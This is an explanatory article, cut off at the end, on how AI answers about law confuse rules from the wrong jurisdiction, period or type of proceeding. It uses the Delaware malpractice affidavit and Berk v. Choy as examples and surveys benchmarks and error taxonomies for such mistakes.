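# Jurisdiction and context conflation in AI answers about law and regulated domains

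## How place, time and procedure limit a legal rule

Jurisdiction and context conflation is an error AI systems make when answering questions about law, tax, medicine and other regulated fields. The system gives a real rule from the wrong place, period or kind of proceeding, or combines several such rules into one that applies nowhere. Suppose a patient in Delaware asks how long she has to file an expert's statement supporting a malpractice claim, and the system gives her Pennsylvania's deadline. A Pennsylvania court would enforce that deadline, but if she relied on it in Delaware, the court clerk would refuse her complaint.

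Lawyers deal with these limits so routinely that they often leave them unstated, so anyone who learns law by reading can easily miss them. *Scope* here means the place, period and type of proceeding in which a rule applies. The *governing rule* is the rule whose scope covers the question asked.

### Place and authority

A jurisdiction is a territory with its own body of law, though lawyers also use the word for a court's power to hear a case. Countries are jurisdictions, and many contain several smaller ones. The states of the US and the provinces of Canada make their own law on many subjects alongside federal law. The United Kingdom is not a federation, yet Scotland has a different legal system from England and Wales. At the local level, cities pass ordinances, and individual courts write rules about how to run a case.

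Neighboring jurisdictions often have rules that share a name and a purpose but differ in content. More than half of US states require people who sue a professional for malpractice to produce an expert's statement early in the case, usually called an "affidavit of merit" or "certificate of merit", according to the law firm FBT Gibbons in *An Erie Development in Professional Liability Litigation*. Delaware's version covers only medical claims, while New Jersey's also covers claims against lawyers and architects. Deadlines differ too. A Pennsylvania claimant has sixty days after suing to file the certificate, as Bibas (2026) explained for a federal appeals court in *DiFraia v. Ransom*. The Delaware Code's chapter *Health-Care Medical Negligence Insurance and Litigation* requires the affidavit to accompany the complaint, and sixty days is only the length of the single extension that the court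 may grant for good cause if the claimant asks in time.

Place also decides which earlier rulings a court has to follow. A court must follow a *binding* authority, but it may consider a *persuasive* one and is free to reject it. In the US, federal trial courts (district courts) must follow the court of appeals for their region, or "circuit", and every court must follow the Supreme Court on federal law. A state's highest court makes the final decision on what that state's own law means. Delaware is in the Third Circuit and North Carolina is in the Fourth, so a Third Circuit ruling binds a federal judge in Delaware but is only persuasive for one in North Carolina.

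In *DiFraia*, a Pennsylvania prisoner sued after his prison took him off a medication for opioid addiction. He cited rulings by federal trial courts, including one in Maine, on prisons that denied such medication. The Third Circuit replied that "district-court cases do not bind us" and also explained why those cases differed from his. The Maine ruling was real and on a closely related subject, and a lawyer could properly cite it, but the Third Circuit did not have to follow it.

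### When a rule is in force

A statute has at least two dates that matter, the day it becomes law and the day it takes effect. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Titles 10 and 18 of the Delaware Code*, which created the affidavit requirement, became law on July 11, 2003 and took effect ninety days later. A patient who sued that September did not need an affidavit, although the act had already passed. The 2003 text required dismissal of a suit without an affidavit, but under the current text the clerk must not accept a complaint without one unless the claimant has asked for more time.

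If the law changes between the events and the lawsuit, the law at the time of the events usually governs. Lawyers call this principle non-retroactivity. The main reason for it is fairness, since people should be able to learn the legal consequences of an act before they commit it. The encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* defines a law as retroactive when it attaches new legal consequences to conduct that came before it took effect. The leading US case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the Civil Rights Act of 1991 to claims that arose before the act took effect.

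US legislatures can generally override the presumption against retroactivity in a civil statute by clearly stating that they intend it to apply retroactively, but the Constitution forbids them to punish people under a criminal law passed after they acted. The presumption also protects substantive rights more than procedure, so a new rule about how to conduct a lawsuit may well apply to a suit over old events.

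Judges can disagree about which event determines whether a statute applies. In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided the case of a Greek immigrant who had pleaded guilty to a counterfeiting offense in 1994 and had trouble re-entering the country after a short trip in 2003. A 1996 statute had made re-entry harder for people with such convictions. The majority focused on the 1994 crime and refused to apply the later statute. Three dissenting justices focused on the 2003 return, which came after the statute, so they did not consider applying it retroactive.

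Legislatures can prevent such disputes with *transitional rules*, provisions that determine whether the old or new law applies to a case. The chapter of the Delaware Code that now contains the affidavit requirement has had one since it was enacted. The chapter applies to actions brought after April 26, 1976. It also applies to the remaining steps of actions pending on that date, unless this would be unfeasible or unjust, in which case the former procedures continue. The procedures governing a malpractice suit begun in 1975 could therefore have changed partway through.

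Court rulings differ from statutes in how they apply to past events. When the US Supreme Court interprets federal law, other courts generally apply that interpretation to every case still open before them, even if the events happened before the ruling.

### Substance and procedure

Substantive law defines people's rights and duties, such as the standard of care a doctor owes a patient. Procedural law governs how a court deals with a dispute, including what the parties must file, by when, and in what form. A court normally follows its own procedure even when another system's substantive law decides the case. For example, an English court hearing a dispute over a contract governed by French law will use French law to decide what the parties owe each other, and English rules to run the hearing.

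A court's location does not by itself determine whose law applies. *Vertical Choice of Law* (Gómez-Arostegui, 2026), a handout for law students, gives the example of a car accident on the border between California and Oregon that leads to a suit in a federal court in Washington State. The court would use Washington's rules for choosing between the laws of different states, and those rules might lead it to apply either California's or Oregon's negligence law.

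The US is more complicated because federal courts hear many cases that depend on state law, mainly under *diversity jurisdiction*, the power to decide disputes between citizens of different states. The basic rule for these cases comes from *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Harry Tompkins lost an arm in Pennsylvania when an open door on a passing train struck him. Under Pennsylvania law, a railroad owed almost no duty of care to people walking along its tracks. To escape that rule, he sued in a federal court in New York, where a jury awarded him $30,000 under a more generous "general law" (Federal Judicial Center, *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, 2020). The Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania's law governed, and Tompkins ended up with nothing. Since then, federal courts hearing claims under state law have applied the state's substantive law and federal procedure.

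It can be hard to tell whether a rule is substantive or procedural. A deadline for suing looks procedural, yet federal courts must apply the state's deadline to a state-law claim. Gómez-Arostegui writes that the two labels "are conclusions, not methods of analysis." Under *Hanna v. Plumer* (1965), federal courts can sometimes avoid the question. The court first asks whether one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the national rules for civil suits in federal court, covers the point. If a valid Federal Rule does, it displaces the state law, and the court need not decide whether the state law was substantive.

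### The Delaware affidavit before and after *Berk v. Choy*

Place, time and procedure all affect whether a person who sues a doctor for malpractice under Delaware law must file an expert's affidavit. The requirement depends on the court and the date.

| Where the claimant sues | Before January 20, 2026 | Since January 20, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware state court | Yes | Yes |
| Federal court in Delaware | Yes | No |

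In state court, Delaware's statute requires an expert affidavit stating that there are reasonable grounds to believe each defendant was negligent, with the expert's current curriculum vitae attached. The statute makes exceptions for a few kinds of obvious accident, such as surgery on the wrong patient or an object mistakenly left inside the body. Delaware's judges still enforce these requirements. On July 15, 2026, the Delaware Superior Court rejected an affidavit in *Boyington v. Redner's Markets, Inc* (2026) because the expert had not supplied a curriculum vitae. The judge allowed fifteen days to correct the affidavit, or the case would be dismissed.

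The federal half of the table changed because of a suit by Harold Berk, a Florida resident who hurt his ankle on a visit to Delaware. He sued a hospital and a doctor in federal court there over his treatment, but filed no affidavit. The district court dismissed the case and the Third Circuit agreed, reasoning that the Federal Rules did not address the matter and that Delaware's requirement was substantive under *Erie*. FBT Gibbons counts the Tenth Circuit on the Third's side and six circuits against them. The Fourth Circuit had refused to apply West Virginia's equivalent since 2021, according to the law firm Ward and Smith's *Supreme Court Confirms That State Affidavit-of-Merit Laws Don't Apply in Federal Court* (2026). Before 2026, an answer about "federal court" therefore also had to specify which circuit the court was in.

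The Supreme Court reversed 9–0 on January 20, 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's case page *Berk v. Choy* (2026), the Court held that Delaware's affidavit requirement conflicts with a valid Federal Rule and does not apply in federal court. Mann (2026), in *Justices reject state limits on malpractice actions for cases in federal court*, explains that Rule 8 requires "a short and plain statement of the claim", which Justice Amy Coney Barrett read as the most a claimant must provide at that stage. The claimant therefore does not yet need to provide evidence, and an affidavit is evidence. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through other Federal Rules. Because a Federal Rule settled the point, the Court never decided whether the affidavit requirement is substantive. Summarizing *Berk* as holding that the requirement is procedural would therefore misstate the law, even though the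 outcome would be correct.

The relevant date is less obvious than the table suggests. DiFraia sued in 2023, and the district court dismissed his negligence claim because he had no Pennsylvania certificate. That was correct under a 2011 Third Circuit precedent that bound the trial judge. The Third Circuit revived the claim on March 31, 2026, because *Berk* had been decided while his appeal was pending. The dates of his treatment and complaint made no difference. The court also applied *Berk*'s holding on Delaware's requirement to Pennsylvania's, which it treated as analogous.

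Much of Delaware law still applies in federal court after *Berk*. The same chapter of the code gives most malpractice claimants two years from the injury to sue, and under settled law a federal judge must still apply that deadline. Berk could avoid the affidavit because he lived in Florida, but a Delaware resident suing a Delaware doctor has no diversity of citizenship, so she will ordinarily be in state court and will need one.

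None of this appears in the text of the statute, which still forbids anyone to file a health-care negligence suit "in this State" without an affidavit and does not mention federal courts. Local rules can lag too. The federal court in New Jersey did not propose deleting its local-rule passage on scheduling affidavits of merit until June 12, 2026, almost five months after *Berk*.

### Terms for language models

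A *language model* is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Whatever the model can reproduce about Delaware malpractice law comes from those numbers, which also encode material about the other forty-nine states. Nobody labels each rule with its jurisdiction and date during training, so the model has to learn those connections from the text.

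The *training cut-off* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cut-off in mid-2025 could have been trained on the Third Circuit's ruling against Berk but not on the Supreme Court's reversal. One way around this is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents from the web or a legal database and gives them to the model before it answers. The result depends on what the software finds. The Delaware statute alone would not be enough to answer a question about federal court.

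A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company running a product places before the user's message, such as an instruction to answer under English law unless the user names another country. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. Writing a fair legal benchmark takes some care, because a question about the Delaware affidavit that named neither the court nor the date would have no single right answer.

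## What counts as conflation and what does not

An answer *conflates* if it is incorrect for the scope the question is about, and either would be correct for the same question in another scope or combines parts of the correct answers for several scopes.

In the example of the Delaware patient who is given Pennsylvania's deadline, q is the question of when she must file the expert's statement, s is Delaware's state courts today, and t is Pennsylvania. The answer "sixty days" is wrong for s and right for t, so we can't classify it without knowing where the question comes from.

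*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) defines "warrant" as a relation between a legal claim, the authority offered for it and a legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim fails if the authority does not support it in that context. Conflation is narrower than failure of warrant because the wrong answer must also be correct in another context, or consist of parts that are. This condition helps to distinguish a model that has learned a rule but applies it in the wrong context from one that never learned a rule.

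Checking whether a wrong answer is correct in another state does not perfectly separate conflation from guessing. Some states require an expert's statement in malpractice suits and others do not, so any wrong yes or no about the requirement is correct in some other state, even if the model was only guessing. A detailed answer is better evidence of conflation. If a model tells a Delaware patient to file a "certificate of merit" within sixty days, it has given Pennsylvania's deadline and name for the document, and it is unlikely to have guessed both.

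### Four forms

*Substitution* is the simplest form of conflation. The model gives one rule, unaltered, from another scope. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that poses the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law, uses the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. German law may require the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. A model that tells a Californian teenager that his contract needs a guardian's ratification has substituted the Chinese rule.

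*Blending* combines parts of different jurisdictions' laws into a rule that none of them has. Suppose the model says the teenager's contract stands unless his guardian cancels it. The guardian's role comes from Chinese or German law, and the idea that the contract stands until someone cancels it comes from California law. Blends are harder to detect than substitutions because no single statute contains the whole answer, so a checker has to trace each part separately.

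*Overgeneralization* means presenting a majority rule as universal. For example, a model might say that all American malpractice claimants must file an expert's statement. This is false because some states have no such requirement. The answer counts as conflation only when the claimant is in one of those states, because it then gives her other states' rule. A claimant in Delaware's state courts would still be told correctly that she must file the statement.

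When a question names no place, a model may make a *silent assumption about scope* by picking one and answering without mentioning the choice. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, call the danger "institutional-framework misselection risk". Their example is a question about unemployment insurance that a model answers with US rules, although the user lives in Germany or China. The answer conflates only if the model has guessed wrong. Wang and Suresh propose that the model ask for the location or state which place the answer covers.

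An answer that says "under US federal law" is accurate about US law, and a reader in Germany can see that it does not apply to her. Wang and Suresh's labels do not separate such answers from those that leave the jurisdiction unstated, since an answer counts as American whether it names the US or only refers to a US agency. By contrast, when a question contains no clue to the user's country, the scoring rubric of *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, penalizes an answer that treats US agencies or programs as the norm, unless the answer prominently says that it is specific to the US or prompts the user to check local rules. The penalty applies even if the user happens to be American. That seems right to me as a matter of scoring, since she got the correct rule only through a lucky guess about her country.

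### Other errors that can look the same

*Fabrication* means inventing a case, statute or quotation. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) filed at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had written. Looking up the citations is enough to expose such inventions, but it would not expose an answer that applied Pennsylvania's sixty-day rule where it doesn't apply, because the rule exists.

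Ignorance can produce a refusal, a vague answer or a number that is correct in no jurisdiction. It can also produce a number that is correct somewhere by accident, so the details of an answer help distinguish ignorance from conflation.

A model can also state the law correctly but cite a source that does not support it. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by Stanford's AI institute (HAI) of a study of legal research tools, calls this error "misgrounded". In conflation, the source often does support the sentence, but the sentence does not answer the question. For example, the Pennsylvania rule fully supports "the claimant has sixty days", but the question was about Delaware. Software that checks only whether a source supports the sentence next to it will therefore pass the answer.

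*Staleness* can involve both conflation and ignorance. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* that states could not place an "undue burden" on abortion, and in 2022 it overruled that decision in *Dobbs*. A model that still gives *Casey*'s test as current federal constitutional law conflates across time, because its answer was right for an earlier period. If the model's training cut-off came before *Dobbs*, the cause is ignorance of the change, but the answer still counts as conflation because that term describes the answer rather than its cause.

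The reason for an error still affects what a tester can conclude from it. Applying *Casey* shows that a model failed to keep rules and dates together if the model can explain that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, but not if it never saw *Dobbs*. Stanford HAI reports that Lexis+ AI, a research tool connected to a legal database, made this error almost two years after *Dobbs*. Ignorance of the ruling is a weak explanation for the tool's error.

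### Hard cases

A user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether she has thirty days to appeal. Thirty days is the ordinary limit, but the same federal rule allows sixty when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz use this example to show how a real, relevant source can fail to support an answer. Answering "thirty days" is better called a missed exception than a conflation, because both limits belong to the same rule and apply in the same courts at the same time. Which limit applies depends on who the parties are. If every such condition counted as part of a rule's scope, every misapplied rule would be a conflation, and the term would no longer pick out a distinct kind of error. Someone could still reasonably argue that suits against the government are a separate type of proceeding.

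**The right result from the wrong country's law.** Suppose the 16-year-old lives in Germany, his parents refuse to approve the membership, and the model says that the contract fails because of a provision of Chinese law. German law may well lead to the same result. If the question was only whether the contract binds him, the answer matches a(q, s) and is not conflation. If the question also asked for the legal basis, a(q, s) includes the German provision and the answer is conflation. A tester has to decide in advance whether the legal basis is part of the answer. Yang and colleagues report scores for both cases. Their accuracy score measures only the conclusion, while their "Grounded Joint" score gives no credit for a wrong conclusion and scores a right one by its citations.

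Scoring only the conclusion can hide legal errors in the reasoning. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI agents on Chinese law and examined both their reasoning and their answers. On average, 68% of the correct answers to objective questions came with at least one substantive legal error in the reasoning. That figure includes errors of every kind, many of them unrelated to scope. The researchers also kept only objective questions that six other models had failed on every attempt, so the rate for everyday questions may be lower.

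**Foreign authority cited openly.** An AI model that cites a ruling from elsewhere, as the prisoner in *DiFraia* did, makes no error if it says what the ruling is. For a good-faith argument to extend or change the law, Taranukhin and Shwartz require the answer to state current law accurately, present the proposed change as an argument, and disclose opposing authority. The argument doesn't have to be a winning one. They contrast this with presenting a California trial court's order as controlling law in a British Columbia housing dispute, an error that one sentence about the order's status can prevent.

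**A real statute attributed to the wrong court.** After *Berk*, a model might say that Delaware's federal court still requires an expert's affidavit in malpractice suits. If the user is suing in federal court, the answer conflates the two courts by giving her the state-court rule. If she is suing in state court and the model adds the remark in passing, the remark is false, but the answer to her question is right because she still needs the affidavit.

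**No single governing law.** Some disputes properly involve several bodies of law. A malpractice suit in Delaware's federal court, for example, is subject to a state deadline and federal rules on complaints. An answer that combines them is correct, even though it resembles conflation. Dividing the question into smaller ones, each with its own scope, makes it possible to check them one at a time.

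Other questions have no settled answer. Before *Berk*, a federal trial judge whose circuit had not ruled on affidavits had no binding decision to follow, so naming the exact place and date would not have settled the question. The right answer describes the disagreement. A model that reports one side as settled law is overconfident, but it conflates jurisdictions only if it presents another circuit's ruling as binding in that judge's circuit.

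A question can also leave out the facts that determine its scope. In one of Taranukhin and Shwartz's test prompts, a tenant whose landlord will not repair the heating asks how many days she has to file a claim. The deadline depends on where she lives, which she does not say. Their preferred answer explains the usual steps for requesting repairs and asks where she lives and when she notified the landlord.

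### What existing error lists can record

Researchers and publishers have not agreed on a list of AI errors in law. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian writes that a taxonomy "continues to evade us". Existing lists serve different purposes, and most have no separate category for a real rule taken from the wrong jurisdiction or context.

| List | Wrong place | Wrong date | Wrong kind of proceeding |
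| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taranukhin and Shwartz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Partly | Not separately | Not separately |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Charlotin | No | Outdated law only | No |

Taranukhin and Shwartz's scheme comes closest to describing conflation. Its eight failure modes include separate entries for jurisdiction, time, the stage of a case, and treating persuasive authority as controlling. It has no entry for answers that blend rules from different contexts, and it does not require identifying where a misplaced rule does apply. So far they have tried it only on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, so the results don't show how often models make each error.

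The *CrossLex* list has four templates: jurisdiction confusion, rule swapping, overgeneralization and incorrect citation. They correspond well to errors of place, but Yang and colleagues use them to write wrong options for multiple-choice questions. A model can choose a blended rule only if one is among the options, and it cannot silently assume a country because the questions specify the jurisdictions.

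*LexAgentHallu* uses "jurisdiction error" to mean choosing the wrong court or venue. It classes errors about a law's territorial reach as "hierarchy errors", alongside mistakes about the rank of a source. Zhou and colleagues illustrate "period error" with an answer that gives China's general limitation period as two years when it is three. Two years was correct until China changed its law in 2017. The example may therefore be a case of staleness, but the label shows only that the number is wrong.

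Lists of citation errors miss conflation almost entirely. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) draws five types of error from real court filings: nonexistent citations, mismatched case names, wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented content. A filing that accurately quotes a real Maine ruling and treats it as binding in Pennsylvania could pass all five checks. The nearest type is misrepresented content, which covers a case that does not support the point a lawyer cites it for. The legal publisher Lexis plans even narrower labels, which will cover fictional citations, case names, quotations and holdings, according to UNC Law Library.

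With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had made up. A misplaced rule that the judge overlooked, or attributed to ordinary carelessness, will usually not appear. His main categories are fabricated material, false quotes, misrepresented material and outdated advice. Outdated advice has subcategories for overturned cases and repealed laws, and he has used it for filings such as the one in *Lewis v. Eagle County*. It covers old law applied after it stopped being valid, but not new law applied to earlier events.

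Charlotin's database has no category for law from the wrong country or state. In 2024 a court in Navarre, Spain, dealt with a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to draft a criminal complaint that relied on Colombia's criminal code. Charlotin lists the case under "Fabricated", as one invented legal norm, although the Colombian code is real. Anyone looking for wrong-country errors therefore has to read the individual cases.

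## When the question names no jurisdiction

Taranukhin and Shwartz's tenant asks for a filing deadline without saying where she lives, so her question has no single correct answer. If she had said she lived in Delaware and the model gave her another state's deadline, the model would have ignored the location she gave, and a checker could mark the answer wrong. Without a location, nobody can mark "thirty days" right or wrong until she supplies one or the model assumes one. The *default jurisdiction* is the one a model assumes when the question names none.

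The omission is easy to miss because the question is clear. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which could mean more than one thing, from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but leave out information needed to solve it. The tenant's question is underspecified. A housing lawyer would understand it but still have to ask where she lives. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, treats a question as dependent on place if people in several regions could plausibly ask it and need different answers because local rules differ. Questions about legal ages, tax thresholds and speed limits all qualify.

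### Early evidence from *SituatedQA*

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of questions that people had typed into Google, depend on when or where someone asks them. This figure probably understates the role of place, because people who build such collections often reject a question when they can't agree on which location it assumes.

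To get enough questions whose answers depend on place, Zhang and Choi deleted the location from questions that named one. Their annotators judged that roughly 40% of the shortened questions had answers that varied by place. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the US. Because the researchers removed the locations themselves, the 40% does not show how often people leave out a location.

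A system that searched Wikipedia then answered the shortened questions. It matched the answer for the intended place 6.1% of the time, but matched the answer for at least one of the places on the annotators' list 22.6% of the time. Putting the location back into the question raised those figures to 25.0% and 30.7%. This narrowed the gap between them from 16.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so most of the gap came from the missing location.

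Zhang and Choi concluded that their systems were heavily biased toward assuming the US or India. The evidence is stronger for the US than for India. Going by their percentages, the search system correctly answered 10 of 42 American questions, 2 of 20 Indian ones and 19 of the other 443. These systems were far weaker than current models, and the questions were mostly trivia.

### Wang and Suresh's audit

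Wang and Suresh studied default jurisdictions in law and public administration. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as taxes, labor rights, pensions and healthcare, and removed every mention of a country, statute or agency. Typical prompts were "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". A bilingual researcher prepared matching English and Chinese versions.

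Four of the seven models came from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions: with no system prompt, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer "directly and concisely", and with an instruction to give only its "single best response". One bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses without knowing which model wrote each one, and recorded the country whose rules each response mainly used.

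The table pools the seven models and gives the percentage of responses in each category.

| Rules used in the response | English, no system prompt | English, one answer only | Chinese, no system prompt | Chinese, one answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | 23.6 | 74.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| China | 3.6 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Another single jurisdiction | 1.2 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Several jurisdictions compared | 46.2 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
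| No particular jurisdiction | 25.5 | 8.3 | 35.5 | 42.9 |

In English, the instruction to give one answer tripled the share of responses that used US rules and almost eliminated comparisons between countries. In Chinese, it made little difference to the share that used China's rules, which was already about half. When the prompt asked for a direct and concise answer instead, 25% of English responses used US rules, about the same as with no system prompt. A company that only tells its chatbot to be brief may not be making it much more likely to default to US rules.

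The language of the question mattered more than the developer's home country. Under the one-answer instruction, the Chinese developers' models used US rules for 81.1% of English prompts, compared with 69.6% for the American developers' models. In all three conditions, all seven models used US rules more often in English and Chinese rules more often in Chinese.

These percentages are not error rates, since an American answer is correct for an American user and the US label includes answers that state their scope. The prompts are also unlike most real requests for help. A general essay is a reasonable response to "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", but not to a worker who asks whether her employer is underpaying her. The models might well answer for a single country more often when the question is that specific.

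The annotator's labels seem fairly reliable, since a second coder relabeled 150 responses and agreed on 83.3%. The cause of the pattern is much less certain. Wang and Suresh suggest that English text on the web is disproportionately American, that Chinese text about institutions mostly concerns mainland China, and that human feedback during training may reinforce an American default. They did not test these explanations and could not see whether the companies running some of the models had added hidden instructions about location. The Chinese prompts also contain a clue the English ones lack, because they use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong.

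The audit covers only two languages and does not measure harm to users. Wang and Suresh do cite a report in CanadianSME magazine of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that had applied US rules to Canadians, but they don't say whether those users had mentioned Canada.

*WildSEEK* provides some evidence from real English questions sent to chatbots. Three models released in 2026 treated US institutions or rules as the norm, without a warning, in 9.1% of answers written without web search and 13.1% of those written with it. The rate is presumably higher for questions that depend on place, since only about 8% of the questions concern law and many of the others have the same answer everywhere. The figures are rough because, even after discussing their disagreements, the two human annotators agreed less on this criterion than on any other for which the researchers report agreement (a kappa of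 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Do models ask for what is missing?

Wang and Suresh did not separately label responses that asked where the user lives, so their audit does not show how often models asked. Studies of questions that lack other kinds of information suggest that models seldom ask for it unless instructed to.

In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), students read about real civil cases and then wrote requests for legal advice from memory. Students without legal training left out almost a third of the details that mattered most to the outcome. The researchers gave the incomplete requests to three models. Depending on the model, only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies said that the information was inadequate, while 34.4% to 41.3% predicted the outcome anyway. Roughly another third gave general advice covering the different possibilities. The missing details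 were facts such as who had paid for a house, and all the cases were Chinese. A missing jurisdiction might be easier for a model to detect, because so many legal questions have the same gap.

Research agents, which run a series of searches and then write a long report, can have the same problem. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these agents by removing details such as the place or period from mostly academic questions. The agents usually failed to notice that details were missing. When they did notice, they were more likely to state an assumption and continue than to ask. Their reports met the original need less well, although the cited sources supported the text about as well as before. The agents also took fewer search terms from the question and apparently more from what they had learned in training. An agent that assumes American law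 by default could therefore search for American rules and produce an accurate, well-sourced report about the wrong country.

Training models to reason may make this worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that such training made models 24% worse, on average, at holding back when they should not give a definite answer. Developers can instead build clarifying questions into the product. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies the key information missing from a legal question and asks for it, with options to choose from, before giving its analysis.

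### What each response costs the user

A correct guess about jurisdiction does the user no harm, but she has to discover a wrong one herself, and she probably asked because she did not know the rules. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants and international students are especially at risk because they may write in one country's language while living under another's law. A model that assumes a country at the start of a conversation without saying so may also rely on that assumption in every later answer.

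Asking a clarifying question can improve the answer, but it takes the user time and helps only if it brings out facts the model needs. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely models' predictions matched the courts' decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on the incomplete requests. Its score rose to 0.56 after exchanges that drew out the missing facts and fell to 0.39 after exchanges that did not.

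A question about location is less likely to be irrelevant, and most people can answer easily. But a user's home may not be the place that matters. Harold Berk, for example, lived in Florida but needed to know Delaware law. It would be better to ask where the events happened and, if there is a lawsuit, which court is hearing it.

Instead of asking for the jurisdiction, a product could infer it from the user's account or network address. This would often give the right country, but Berk's home address would have pointed to Florida, and a network address cannot show whether a case is in state or federal court.

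Stating the assumed jurisdiction takes one sentence. A reader elsewhere still gets an answer she cannot use, but she can see why and reply with her own location. Wang and Suresh recommend putting the statement at the beginning of the answer. The statement helps only if the reader notices it and realizes that the law differs where she lives.

Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed anything missing. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents noticed mainly the more serious gaps. The scores also measured how well each answer met the original, complete request, so they would not show the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it if it is wrong.

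Covering several jurisdictions works when there are only a few possibilities. For the Delaware affidavit, two sentences can cover state and federal court, but a list of tenants' deadlines in all fifty states would be too long to read. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back from answering when they should, accepts either a clarifying question or an answer that includes several perspectives, but not a single answer with no disclaimer.

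A model can also combine general guidance with a question, as in Taranukhin and Shwartz's preferred answer to the tenant. A flat refusal to discuss housing law would protect her from a wrong deadline but give her no help, and they mark it down.

### Is a default jurisdiction reasonable?

People rarely name their country when they ask someone nearby about the law, because both are usually in it. Zhang and Choi note that people don't always consider such questions ambiguous, since they normally assume the present time and place. If almost all of a product's users live in one country, asking each for a location wastes most people's time. A company can also set a default in its system prompt. Many questions also contain clues about the jurisdiction. Under the scoring rules for *WildSEEK*, a mention of the NHS, Britain's public health service, is enough to establish that the context is not American.

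Assuming a country without telling the user is harder to justify when a wrong answer would do more harm. Suppose nine users in ten live in the assumed country. For every ten users, guessing avoids ten clarifying questions and gives one person the wrong country's rule. That is worthwhile only if the wrong rule does less harm than asking all ten. Guessing may be justified for people curious about how minimum wages work, but not for people who need to know a filing deadline. The errors also fall repeatedly on people whose language or wording suggests a country whose law doesn't apply to them.

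A national default may not identify a single rule, because knowing that the tenant is in the US doesn't establish which state's deadline applies. Wang and Suresh labeled only the country or region, so an answer they counted as American could describe federal law, one state's law or a general pattern across states. A default is therefore easiest to justify when the law is the same throughout the assumed country and the answer names that country at the start. When the tenant's deadline depends on her state, the model should ask for the state before giving a number.

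## When the answer uses another place's law

A tenant who says she lives in Delaware has told the model which state's law applies. If it still gives her the wrong deadline, it may never have learned Delaware's rule properly, or it may have used the rule of a larger or more familiar state. More Delaware law in the training data would help if the model hasn't learned the rule, but might do little if it has and gives her New York's anyway. Most published tests don't distinguish between these errors, so a high error rate for a small jurisdiction isn't by itself evidence of conflation.

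### How *CrossLex* works

To build *CrossLex*, released in August 2026, Yang and colleagues chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law that arise in China, California and Germany alike, and recorded each place's rule with its official sources. They varied the details of each issue to produce seven sets of facts, 385 in all, and banned words that would reveal a country. A language model then drafted multiple-choice questions from these facts, three other models screened them, and two legally trained reviewers checked each question that passed. The final set has 6,149 questions, with a fifth of the material reserved for testing.

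The questions come in three formats, illustrated here with the 16-year-old's paid online membership. A single-jurisdiction question names one place, such as California, and asks what happens to the contract there. A combination question offers several sets of conclusions, each covering China, California and Germany, and only one set is entirely correct. A matching question lists the possible conclusions separately and asks the model to assign one to each place. For example, the model should assign the guardian's ratification to China and the minor's own right to cancel to California. It passes only if all three assignments are right. Yang and colleagues call this matching "binding", a term unrelated to binding precedent.

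OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of the single-jurisdiction questions and 98.1% of the combination questions correctly, but only 43.7% of the matching questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.3%, 98.7% and 86.9% on the same three types. Yang and colleagues conclude that recognizing a legal rule and keeping track of which jurisdiction it belongs to are separate abilities.

### Why the easy questions were easy

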